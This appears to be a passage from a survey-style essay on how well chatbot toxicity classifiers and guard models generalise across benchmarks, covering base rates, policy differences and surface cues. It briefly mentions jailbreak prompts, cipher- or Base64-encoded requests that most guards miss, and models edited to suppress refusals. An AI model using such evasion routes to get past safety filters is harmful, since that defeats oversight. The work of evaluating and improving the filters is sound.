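Researchers still use these classifiers to measure toxicity in chat logs. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had published through share links. They ran OpenAI's moderation service and Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, on the messages, as Zhao and colleagues had done for WildChat. The table gives the percentage of messages flagged.

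| Messages | Detoxify | OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|
| ShareChat, users | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| ShareChat, chatbots | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| WildChat, users | 8.12 | 6.05 |
| WildChat, chatbots | 3.91 | 5.18 |

Detoxify rated ShareChat's users more than twice as toxic as the chatbots, while OpenAI's service rated the chatbots slightly more toxic than the users. The two classifiers also ranked the chatbots differently. Detoxify flagged Claude's replies most often, at 6.4%, while OpenAI's service flagged Grok's most often, at 6.3%, and put Claude in the middle at 3.1%. ShareChat has only 946 Claude conversations, however. Yan and colleagues suspect that the two classifiers respond differently to the way users and assistants write. Detoxify also covers fewer languages, so the two may not have scored exactly the same messages.

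The measured toxicity rate also depends on the threshold. Both studies counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, a very low threshold. The September 2026 version of *sharetrawl*, a dataset that extends ShareChat, used a threshold of 0.5 and got a rate of 1.7%. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model from Meta, flagged 4.8% of the same number of messages at a threshold of 0.9. There are no human labels to show which rate is more accurate, and the two models apply different policies.

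In WildChat, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service often flagged different messages. Both flagged only 3.73% of user messages, and at least one flagged 10.46%. When Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one had flagged, most were toxic. If every flagged message was toxic, OpenAI's service caught at most 58% of the toxic messages and Detoxify at most 78%, since there may be others that neither flagged.

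The share of messages a classifier flags equals the true share of toxic messages times recall, divided by precision. On ToxicChat, OpenAI's service would have flagged about 1% of messages, while people labeled 7.1% as toxic. If its precision and recall were the same on ShareChat, the 2.9% it flagged there would imply that 21% of user messages were toxic. If the classifier were perfect, the true share would be 2.9%. The 21% figure is unreliable because OpenAI has since updated the service and ToxicChat's labels follow a different policy, but the gap between the two figures shows that a flag rate is a poor estimate of toxicity when recall is unknown.

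Comparisons between collections are somewhat more reliable, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. Both classifiers flagged user messages in ShareChat at about half the rate they did in WildChat, which is decent evidence that ShareChat contains less of what these tools detect. This doesn't show that people have become more polite to chatbots or ask them for less harmful material, because ShareChat contains only conversations that people chose to publish, while WildChat logged everything its users typed. The two collections also differ in languages, and a classifier that misses more in one language will make the collection with more text in that language look less toxic.

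Researchers can correct a flag rate for false alarms by checking a sample of the flagged messages by hand. Zeng and colleagues found that their word list and OpenAI's harassment and hate categories together flagged 3.0% of user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. After multiplying each group of flags by its measured precision, they estimated that 0.90% of messages really mistreated the assistant. Correcting for misses is harder because someone has to read messages that no detector flagged. Zeng and colleagues read 29 of these and found four missed cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.5% to 30.6% for the share of unflagged messages that mistreated the assistant. The sample is tiny and may not be representative, but even at the low end of that interval, the two detectors would have missed more messages than they flagged.

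## Do guard models carry over from one benchmark to another?

Guard models are far larger than the detectors in the original ToxicChat test, and their developers train them on conversations with language models instead of tweets. Both differences should help on unfamiliar data. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025), Alibaba tested its own guard and seven others on seven public sets of English prompts. The table gives some of the F1 scores for unsafe prompts, in percent.

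| Guard model | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | WildGuardTest | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.4 | 82.1 | 54.2 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 72.1 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 75.6 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 98.5 | 75.2 |
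| PolyGuard 7B | 71.5 | 74.1 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict mode) | 68.9 | 68.8 | 88.9 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

NVIDIA built NemoGuard and both Aegis sets. The research institute Ai2 built WildGuard and WildGuardTest, and some of its researchers worked on PolyGuard.

Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 53.8 on ToxicChat and 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests. Every guard in the table does worse on ToxicChat, and much of the gap comes from the share of unsafe prompts in each test set, which affects F1 even when a guard generalises perfectly. Suppose a guard catches 90% of unsafe prompts and flags 5% of safe ones on every benchmark. Its F1 would be 92 on a test set where half the prompts are unsafe. On ToxicChat, where about 7% are unsafe, its F1 would be 70, because 42% of the prompts it flagged would be safe.

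### Test sets with nothing safe in them

SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, all unsafe. Without safe prompts there can be no false positives, so precision is always 100% and F1 reduces to 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall. On sets like this, F1 makes a model's misses look smaller than they are. Llama Guard 3's F1 of 99.5 means it caught 99 of the 100 prompts, and ShieldGemma's 83.7 means it caught 72. HarmBench's prompts are all unsafe too, and ShieldGemma's F1 of 60.6 there corresponds to a recall of only 43%.

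A program that flagged everything would score 100 on both sets, because neither contains safe items. It would score 47 on OpenAI's moderation set, where 31% of the items are unsafe, and 13 on ToxicChat. A guard model that flags readily therefore scores best on the sets that don't measure false alarms.

Bassani and Sanchez (2024) collected 40 datasets for testing guard models in *GuardBench*, and 19 of them contain only unsafe items. They report recall instead of F1 for those 19, and warn that good results on them don't show that a guard is good in general, because the sets can only expose weaknesses.

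### Home advantage

ShieldGemma 9B scores 10 points higher than WildGuard on OpenAI's set but about 35 points lower on WildGuardTest, so a company choosing between the two guards would pick a different one depending on which benchmark it used. The base rate cannot explain this reversal, because both guards get the same prompts on each benchmark.

Part of the explanation is home advantage, the benefit a guard gets when the test comes from the people who made its training data. WildGuard's developers built its training and test sets together, so the two probably have similarly written prompts and similar standards for what counts as harmful. NemoGuard has the highest Aegis 2.0 score of any guard in the report, but only by half a point.

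A guard can match another on that guard's own benchmark, as Qwen3Guard 8B does by tying with WildGuard on WildGuardTest. However, the report describes Qwen3Guard's training data as a mix of human-annotated and synthetic examples, so it may have included data similar to WildGuard's. The scoring also favours Qwen3Guard a little. Its reported average of 90.0, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, uses the better of its strict and loose modes on each benchmark, and either mode alone averages about 86.

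In GuardBench, Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 models, including several abuse detectors, and marked those whose training included a benchmark's own training data. This makes it easier to measure how much such training raises a model's score on that benchmark. The table gives F1 scores for five of the models, with an asterisk where a model was trained on the dataset's training data.

| Dataset | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | MD-Judge | ToxicChat-T5 | Detoxify |
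|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 56.1 | 42.2 | 81.6* | 82.2* | 26.5 |
| BeaverTails (answers to questions) | 68.6 | 75.5 | 88.7* | 44.8 | 17.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | 74.4 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| HateCheck (hate speech from templates) | 94.2 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 56.2 | 75.7 |
| ConvAbuse | 0.0 | 34.8 | 70.4 | 57.5 | 66.9 |

ToxicChat-T5, a small guard trained on ToxicChat, has the highest score of all 13 models on that dataset. It scores lower than both Llama Guards on every other dataset in the table except ConvAbuse. Its narrow training may not be the only reason, since it is also only about a tenth of their size.

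MD-Judge is a better comparison because it is about as large as the Llama Guards and was trained on both ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Bassani and Sanchez tested four Llama-based guards that were trained on neither: the two in the table and two versions that NVIDIA had trained further. These scored 14 to 39 points below MD-Judge on ToxicChat and 11 to 20 points below it on BeaverTails. On a pool of about 31,000 English prompts from many datasets, MD-Judge led the same four guards by only 1 to 5 points. It is slightly better overall, but most of its lead on ToxicChat and BeaverTails seems to come from having been trained on them.

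The last column shows how much guard models improved on the older classifiers. Detoxify does reasonably well on hate speech, but it caught none of the 977 prompts in a cybersecurity dataset, while the first Llama Guard caught 13% and Llama Guard 2 caught 87%. ConvAbuse, a dataset of people abusing older chatbots, is an exception. Although Llama Guard has about 60 times as many parameters as Detoxify, it caught none of the abuse, probably because its policy covers hate but not ordinary insults.

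### Cautious on one benchmark, permissive on another

An F1 score doesn't show whether a guard's mistakes are mostly misses or mostly false alarms. Some guards mostly miss harmful content on one benchmark and mostly raise false alarms on another.

WildGuard is a good test case because it comes in one size and has a fixed prompt, so testers can't rewrite its policy. Qwen3Guard's developers found that WildGuard matched the Aegis labels well but flagged far too much content in OpenAI's dataset. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues found the opposite problem on TRACE, where WildGuard missed unsafe content at a considerably higher rate than it flagged safe content.

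TRACE contains 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts come from a collection of harmful requests, many of them disguised in one of ten ways, and the safe ones come from WildChat. Four reasoning models wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer for each prompt. Two had been edited to suppress refusals, which provided more harmful text to test on. Three larger language models then labelled everything by majority vote, and people stepped in when the models couldn't support a label with an exact quotation. The labels therefore mostly reflect what other language models classify as unsafe.

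The 18 guards had an average F1 of 76 on prompts, 66 on reasoning and 71 on final answers. WildGuard fell from 86 on prompts to 60 on reasoning. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the hardest of the three to judge, but the drop from prompts is partly another base-rate effect. About 57% of the prompts were unsafe, compared with 46% of the reasoning, so a guard that flagged everything would score roughly 73 on prompts and 63 on reasoning. The gap between reasoning and answers is better evidence for their conclusion, because 45% of the answers were unsafe, almost the same share as for reasoning.

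ShieldGemma's results differ even more between benchmarks. On TRACE, both the 2B and 9B versions (named for their billions of parameters) wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *POLY-GUARD*. In ten of their twelve test areas, ShieldGemma 2B caught about 5% or fewer of the unsafe items, and in finance and law it caught none.

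Poly-Guard, a benchmark that shares its name with the PolyGuard guard model, covers subjects that most safety datasets leave out. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents, from the rules of social networks to guidance from bar associations and financial regulators, and had GPT-4o turn them into over 1,000 specific rules. Language models with weak or no safety training wrote examples that broke each rule. Kang and colleagues then used a second prompt to request the smallest edit that would make each example harmless while keeping its sensitive subject. The benchmark has over 100,000 items. About half are safe, and many of the safe ones closely resemble an unsafe one.

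The prompt might explain ShieldGemma's reversal, because ShieldGemma checks text only against the rule that the tester supplies. Given a rule against hate speech, it won't flag a request for help with insider trading. Model size can't explain the reversal, because both studies tested the 2B version.

Llama Guard 2 gives cleaner evidence because its behaviour changes within Poly-Guard. It caught only 36% of the unsafe private messages from social media, but 87% of the unsafe legal content. Its F1 on legal content was 62, lower than the 67 it would have scored by flagging everything, so it must have flagged most of the harmless legal items too. Both results come from the same model, and the researchers built both parts of the dataset in much the same way, so the subject matter is the most likely cause.

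Some differences between benchmarks are too large to be explained by subject matter. The first version of MD-Judge, apparently the model that did well in GuardBench, caught about 5% or fewer of the unsafe items in eleven of Poly-Guard's twelve areas. The second version caught between 45% and 90%. The first version probably received its input in a format it had not been trained on. If so, its Poly-Guard scores are weak evidence of which harms it can recognise.

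### How much do size and wording matter?

Bassani and Sanchez tested the effect of wording directly. They gave Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model with no special safety training, two policies that overlap heavily in content but differ in wording and structure. One was the moderation prompt from Mistral's developers, and the other was MD-Judge's policy. With MD-Judge's policy, Mistral's F1 on ToxicChat rose from 41.5 to 67.1. It also improved on most of the other datasets and often beat MD-Judge itself, a Mistral model trained on safety data. On one set of conversations, though, its F1 fell from 64.8 to 42.7. Changing the policy can therefore move a model's F1 by more than 20 points in either direction, which is as large as many of the gaps between guards.

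The effect of size is less consistent. In Wu and colleagues' test, larger versions of the same guard usually did better. In the Qwen3Guard report, ShieldGemma 27B has about the same average score as the 9B version, and Llama Guard 4 12B does worse than Llama Guard 3 8B. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a guard with four billion parameters had the highest recall of the 14, ahead of larger ones.

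Kang and colleagues also point out that Llama Guard 3 1B had a higher average F1 than the 8B version, 48.5 compared with 42.3, but this is not good evidence that small models make better guards. The 1B model's recall and F1 imply a precision of about 50% in all twelve areas. Since about half of Poly-Guard's items are unsafe, flagging the same number of items at random would do about as well. The 8B model has a lower F1 because it flags much less, but a larger share of its flags are correct.

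A similar problem affects TRACE's test of encoded requests, in which the prompts are written in a cipher or an encoding such as Base64. Most guards did very badly, and WildGuard scored zero on the prompts. ShieldGemma had the highest F1 of all 18 guards on the reasoning that followed, but its 2B and 9B versions have identical scores in every column, which suggests that both flagged everything.

Because a guard's score can depend on its prompt, Artificial Analysis published every prompt it used in its 2026 comparison. It tested guards on 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest, a set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. Most guards ran with their developers' own templates. For ShieldGemma, the company wrote a single broad rule that covered much more than the four categories the model is advertised as covering, so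 a low score could come from the rule as well as the model.

NVIDIA was a partner in the comparison, and several of the guards tested were its own, though Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently. The choice of datasets and the way they are combined still deserve close scrutiny. The headline score gives all three datasets equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts as much as eleven from ToxicChat. WildGuard also has an advantage on the third of the score that comes from its own benchmark. The prompts and datasets are public, so anyone can rerun the test with different datasets or weights.

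### Have the guards already seen the test?

Benchmark contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The duplicated tweets that Arango and colleagues found were a simple case. Contamination is harder to rule out for guard models because many of the benchmarks have been on the web for years, and a developer who asks a language model to write harmful requests for training data may get back prompts the model memorised from a benchmark. Home advantage only requires the training and test data to come from a similar source, whereas with contamination a guard can score well because it has memorised particular prompts.

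*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that ten guard models were between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points less accurate on unpublished prompts than on public ones. The unpublished prompts were few and mostly of harder kinds, so the drop may not be due only to contamination, where a guard has been trained on the public prompts. To isolate the effect of contamination, a benchmark's original authors would have to write more prompts to the same specification after a guard's release, then compare the guard's accuracy on the old and new prompts.

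### Are the losses smaller than those of abuse detectors?

ToxicChat allows the most direct comparison, because researchers have tested both toxicity classifiers and guard models on it and reported F1 for the toxic class. Lin and colleagues' RoBERTa classifiers scored 20 to 54 points lower when trained on older datasets than when trained on ToxicChat. The Llama-based guards in GuardBench scored 14 to 39 points below MD-Judge. Most of the newer guards in the Qwen3Guard report would be 6 to 30 points below MD-Judge, with NemoGuard the closest and Llama Guard 4 the furthest. Qwen3Guard 8B in its loose mode scored 82.8, slightly above MD-Judge.

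The typical loss seems to have shrunk, and the best guards have nearly closed the gap on this dataset, but some still fell short by more than 20 points in 2025.

The comparison is rough, partly because studies of abuse detectors usually report macro-F1. On that measure, the GuardBench losses of 14 to 39 points would be roughly 8 to 21 points, compared with the losses of 20 to 40 points that Yin and Zubiaga called most common for abuse detectors.

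Even scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two guard scores as comparable only if they share a dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and testing software. ToxicChat has at least two versions, so comparing a ToxicChat score from the Qwen3Guard report with one from GuardBench is questionable.

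Guards and abuse detectors also differ in how far the test data is from their training data. The older classifiers usually trained on a single dataset, whereas guards train on mixtures that their developers often don't fully disclose. Training on many datasets seems to help by itself, since Edman and colleagues' hate speech model lost only about 5 points on yes-or-no tasks after training on dozens of other datasets. The guards are also many times larger than BERT or RoBERTa, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from safety training and how much from a better underlying language model.

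Finally, these scores count every disagreement with a benchmark's labels as an error, even when the guard has applied its own policy correctly. For example, a guard whose policy forbids erotica loses points for flagging it on a benchmark whose policy allows it.

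## How much disagreement between guard models is a difference of policy?

When a guard model disagrees with a benchmark because it makes mistakes, the fix is a better guard, but when the two apply different rules, a new prompt or threshold may be enough.

Differences in policy alone can produce a lot of disagreement. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label 62 pairs of images under five written policies. The share of images labeled unsafe ranged from none under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which bans even pictures of a kiss. A filter that applied the most permissive policy perfectly would therefore flag none of the images that the strictest one forbids.

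Something similar happens with text. Qwen3Guard's policy forbids deliberately spreading false information about governments, historical events or public figures. Alibaba tested guard models on 1,412 Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Qwen3Guard's 8B model an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode. Seven other guards scored between 6 and 48. Weakness in Chinese explains only part of the gap, because NemoGuard scored 5.7 on these prompts but 60.7 on a Chinese translation of WildGuardTest. The other guards' policies probably cover this subject thinly or not at all. Since Alibaba wrote both the rule and the test, the scores are poor evidence of which guard is better.

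### Strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is meant to mark the items on which policies differ, but it comes from disagreement between models rather than from two written policies. The developers split their training data into two halves and trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. Changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples moves the boundary between the two classes, so one model flags more than the other. Both models then labelled the second half, and any item they disagreed on became "controversial". The developers repeated the process with the halves swapped. No model labelled the half it was trained on, because it might have memorised those labels.

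The label therefore means that an item lies close to the boundary. That may be because reasonable policies differ on it, or because the item is confusing or mislabelled. The method can also miss differences of policy. If every example of political misinformation in the training data is marked unsafe, both models will probably flag such items confidently, even though another company might allow them.

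The table gives the 8B model's F1 scores on five sets of English prompts, with controversial items counted as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose).

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

On three of the five benchmarks, switching modes changes the score by 12 to 15 points, and neither mode is always better. For comparison, the scores of the seven other guards in the report span 24 points on ToxicChat. Much of the gap between two guards on one benchmark could come from differences in what each counts as unsafe.

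Qwen3Guard's published average relies on choosing the better mode with hindsight, which an operator can't do because it requires labels. An operator could label a sample of their own traffic first and use it to choose a mode, but would then have to stick with that choice.

Policy may not explain the whole difference between modes. Unsafe prompts are rare in ToxicChat, so a prompt the model is unsure about is more likely to be safe there than in a set where half the prompts are unsafe. Loose mode would therefore have an advantage on ToxicChat even if every benchmark followed the same rules.

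The developers also trained a 4B model without the third label. It scored 71.1 on ToxicChat, while the three-label model scored 66.2 in strict mode and 80.9 in loose mode. They take this as evidence that conflicting policies lower the scores of guards that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe". The comparison is a little unfair, because the three-label model is scored twice on each benchmark. Moving the two-label model's threshold might have produced much of the same gain.

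The choice of mode matters much less for replies. On six of the seven sets of English replies, the 8B model's two scores are within 2 points, and on the seventh they are 6 points apart. The developers suggest that some benchmarks label borderline prompts safe because the main model may still answer them safely, while others label them unsafe. There is less to guess once the reply exists, so mismatched policies are mainly a problem for input filters.

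### Relabelling the benchmarks

Another way to separate mistakes from differences in rules is to relabel the benchmarks under one policy and score the guards again. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) did this for part of eight datasets. In the CourtGuard system, one language model argues that a chatbot's reply breaks the rules, another defends the reply and a third decides. All three see excerpts from the policy. The rules came from OpenAI and from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI safety benchmarks.

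People reviewed each case where CourtGuard disagreed with a benchmark's label, and changed the label only if three auditors all agreed with CourtGuard. This changed almost 15% of the labels in a sample of 150 BeaverTails items and 14% in a sample of 270 ToxicChat items.

Not all of these changes reflect a difference in policy. BeaverTails had an "unsafe" label on an answer about whether a pellet gun or a BB gun would hurt more, which looks like an ordinary labelling mistake. In ToxicChat, the original label describes the user's message, but the auditors were judging the reply. If the chatbot had refused a toxic message, or no reply was recorded, the label could change to safe even if everyone agreed on what is toxic. Suleymanov and colleagues don't give separate counts for these causes.

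The table shows the percentage of all 1,785 items in the eight datasets that each system got wrong.

| System | Original labels | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard (gpt-oss-20b, two rounds of debate) | 14.5 | 9.3 |
| WildGuard | 16.0 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.9 | 14.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 24.5 | 21.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.1 | 47.4 |

CourtGuard's improvement is inflated because the auditors reviewed only the items where it disagreed with the benchmark. Its accuracy on ToxicChat rose by 14 points, the same as the share of labels that changed. The other guards' improvements may be too small because nobody reviewed items where one of them was right and both CourtGuard and the benchmark were wrong. The auditors were checking CourtGuard's reasoning, which may have swayed them.

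*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled every item instead of only the disputed cases. Its benchmark, GuardZoo, puts 32,460 items from nine datasets, including ToxicChat, BeaverTails and OpenAI's moderation set, under one list of 15 unsafe categories. Three language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic labelled every item. Mo and colleagues accepted the label when all three agreed on the verdict and the categories. This settled 20,133 items, or 62%, and the other 12,327 went to trained annotators.

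The 38% of items that went to people overstates how often the models disagreed about safety. About a third of the unsafe items belong to more than one category, so the models could easily agree that an item was unsafe but list different categories. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label, because any mistake all three models made went into the benchmark.

Before fine-tuning on GuardZoo's labels, eight guards from the Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma families had accuracies between 45% and 77% on the test items. Afterward, all eight were between 87% and 89%, including a Llama Guard with only one billion parameters. We would expect this convergence if the guards had differed mainly in their rules. But the training and test items came from the same seven datasets, so the guards could also have converged by learning patterns specific to those datasets.

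Mo and colleagues kept the other two datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, out of training. Both had new labels from the same process as the training data, so the policy was the same and only the source of the text was new. The table gives F1 for unsafe items after fine-tuning.

| Guard | Datasets used in training | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 65.6 |
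| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 |

Some of this drop is a base-rate effect, since a smaller share of the held-out items is unsafe. But recall doesn't depend on the base rate, and Qwen3Guard 8B's recall collapsed. If a guard has accuracy A and an F1 of F, the share of all items that it correctly flags is

F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F)).

On the held-out data, Qwen3Guard 8B correctly flagged 5.4% of all items as unsafe, and ShieldGemma correctly flagged 15.4%. At least 15.4% of the items must therefore be unsafe, so Qwen3Guard caught at most 35% of the unsafe items. By the same calculation, it caught at least 84% of the unsafe items in the datasets it had trained on.

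This is the best evidence that a shared policy doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar data. The guard had learned one set of rules from tens of thousands of examples, yet it missed most violations of them in text from other sources. Fine-tuning may have caused some of these misses by fitting the guard too closely to its training datasets. A guard given its rules in a prompt might avoid that.

### Supplying the policy at run time

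Guards vary in how much of their policy an operator can change. Piao and colleagues say that Llama Guard can exempt categories but needs retraining for bigger changes to its structure. Newer guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard and DynaGuard are meant to apply whatever rules the operator writes.

The results for gpt-oss-safeguard are promising. Suleymanov and colleagues gave it a policy based on MLCommons' rules and tested it on about 800 chatbot replies, most of them to jailbreaks. Three people had labelled the replies under the same rules. gpt-oss-safeguard was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 88.5% for WildGuard and 81.5% for Llama Guard 4. On the eight benchmarks with their original labels, WildGuard scored 84.0% and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 81.1%.

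This reversal suggests that a guard performs better when its prompt contains the rules used to assign the labels. However, WildGuard stayed ahead on the eight benchmarks after the audit, so the kind of text probably matters too.

They also tried a task far from chatbot safety, classifying 100 Wikipedia edits, half of them vandalism, with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism in place of the safety policy. Without any retraining, gpt-oss-safeguard classified 90% of the edits correctly. But an ordinary gpt-oss-20b model with the same prompt got 86%, and a difference of four edits could easily be chance. They didn't test either model without the policy, and both had probably seen Wikipedia's rules in pretraining, so it is hard to tell how much the prompt contributed.

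In another experiment, CourtGuard used different amounts of policy text to judge replies from JailJudge, a benchmark of jailbreak attempts. The table gives CourtGuard's accuracy with two underlying models.

| Policy text | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| MLCommons | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| MLCommons and OpenAI | 88.7 | 87.0 |

MLCommons' policy alone helped one model slightly and didn't help the other. Both improved when they were also given OpenAI's rules, perhaps because the two documents together cover more of what the benchmark counts as harmful. A written policy seems to help most when it covers content the model wouldn't otherwise have flagged.

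### Same rules, different wording

Run-time policies bring a new risk that the verdict will depend on how someone phrased the rules. Bassani and Sanchez's test with Mistral 7B could not isolate this effect, because their two policies differed in content as well as wording.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, separated the effect of a policy's content from the effect of its wording. They asked language models to read records of what AI agents had done and decide whether each agent had broken a safety policy. They then rewrote the policy in ways that should not change the verdict, by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions from the middle of the text to the front. Three annotators confirmed that each rewrite kept the meaning. As a control, they ran the identical prompt three times, because a language model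 can answer the same question differently each time. They also compared a strict policy with a lenient one, where the verdict should change in many cases.

All figures in the table are percentages of verdicts. The "reworded" column shows only the changes beyond those that happened with identical prompts.

| Judge | Identical prompt | Reworded | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
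| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

The last column is encouraging for run-time policies, because 515 of the 516 verdicts that changed when the policy became more lenient went from unsafe to safe. The judges' verdicts clearly depended on the rules, and the same model can give opposite verdicts on the same record because the policy is different.

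Rewording had a much smaller effect, but it still affected three of the four small models. For GPT-5.4-mini, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Moving the exceptions was often the most disruptive change, and on its own it changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the control rate. Adding irrelevant details such as a version number or an audit date changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, usually from safe to unsafe.

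Weng and colleagues call a change of verdict "unreasonable" if the case was clear-cut and the rewrite kept the policy's meaning. Between 18% and 43% of the changes in the four small models were unreasonable. Most verdicts did not change at all, so the share of all verdicts that changed unreasonably is smaller. The researchers treat the 18% to 43% range as an upper limit because one of the rewrites moved an exception, which might make the exception seem more important. Without that rewrite, the range is 15% to 34%.

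The figure also depends on the mix of cases. Half of the cases in this part of the test were ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the dataset they came from. A natural mix would include more clear-cut cases, so a larger share of the changed verdicts would probably count as unreasonable, even if fewer verdicts changed overall.

For GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable of the five, 31% of changes were unreasonable. But rewording caused no more changes than rerunning the same prompt, so most of these were probably random. A better measure of the harm from rewording is how many clear-cut verdicts it changed beyond the control rate, which was 3% to 7% in the small models.

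GPT-5.4-mini was the judge least sensitive to rewording under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second, so operators cannot just look up which judge is the most stable. It makes more sense for them to word their own policy in several equivalent ways and see how many verdicts change. Weng and colleagues tested general-purpose models, not guard models, so a guard trained to follow written policies may be more or less stable than these judges.

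### What does a clear policy leave unsettled?

People disagree even when they use the same rules. In Suleymanov and colleagues' test, three people labeled replies under MLCommons' policy, and all three agreed on 88% of replies, averaged over nine sets. The average was 84% without the two easy sets, in which every reply had the same label. Agreement was only 64% for Puzzler, a jailbreak that hints at a harmful subject without naming it. When annotators disagree about a reply, no guard can match them all, so a low score on such replies may not reflect a flaw in the guard.

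The audit of the eight benchmarks gives a rough idea of how much disagreement a shared policy would settle. Relabelling removed 24% of WildGuard's errors, 22% of gpt-oss-safeguard's, 12% of Llama Guard 4's and about 1% of ShieldGemma 9B's. These figures include corrections of ordinary labelling mistakes, but they miss whatever the auditors didn't review. A reasonable guess is that up to a quarter of a good guard's apparent errors on these benchmarks come from the labels or the rules behind them. The share is probably higher for borderline prompts and for subjects that only one of two policies covers, where a clear policy could settle most of the disagreement.

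For every guard except CourtGuard, at least three-quarters of the errors remained after the audit. People would also disagree on some of these, and a few percent may depend on wording or chance. The rest are mistakes by the guard, and GuardZoo's held-out datasets suggest that such mistakes become much more common when the text comes from an unfamiliar source.

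## Do guard models judge harm or surface cues?

Older abuse detectors relied on surface cues, so they flagged harmless posts that named certain groups of people and missed hate expressed in polite language. Guard models share this weakness to varying degrees. Some flag a fifth or more of harmless questions that contain alarming words, while others flag very few. A guard that handles one kind of cue well may also handle another badly.

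Most guards learn by predicting the verdict. For a text x with the correct label y, training adjusts the model to lower the loss

−log p(y | x),

which depends only on the probability that the guard gives to the right label. Anything that separates safe from unsafe examples in the training data lowers this loss, whether it is the harm itself or a word that tends to accompany it. Suppose 95% of the training prompts that mention malware are unsafe. A guard that flags every mention of malware already gets most of them right, so it gains little by learning why the other 5% are safe.

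An extreme case is a prompt that consists only of the word "unsafe", which contains no request. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that Llama Guard gave a blank space a 76% chance of being safe, but gave the word "unsafe" only 18%. The estimate fell from 91% to 53% for Llama Guard 3, but only from 99.5% to 92% for WildGuard.

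Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, fed longer prompts to guard models a tenth at a time. With most guards, the score often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as an alarming fragment appeared. A jump can be correct, since the fragment may be what makes the prompt harmful. But in one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict.

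### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest, one of the three benchmarks in Artificial Analysis' comparison, was built to catch this kind of error. It has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same small model separately on three datasets and tested each version on XSTest. WildGuardMix is the dataset used to train WildGuard. The last column is calculated from the F1 scores they report.

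| Training data | Harmless prompts flagged (%) | Unsafe prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 38.8 | 91 |
| WildGuardMix | 5.6 | 83 |
| ToxicChat | 12.4 | 59 |

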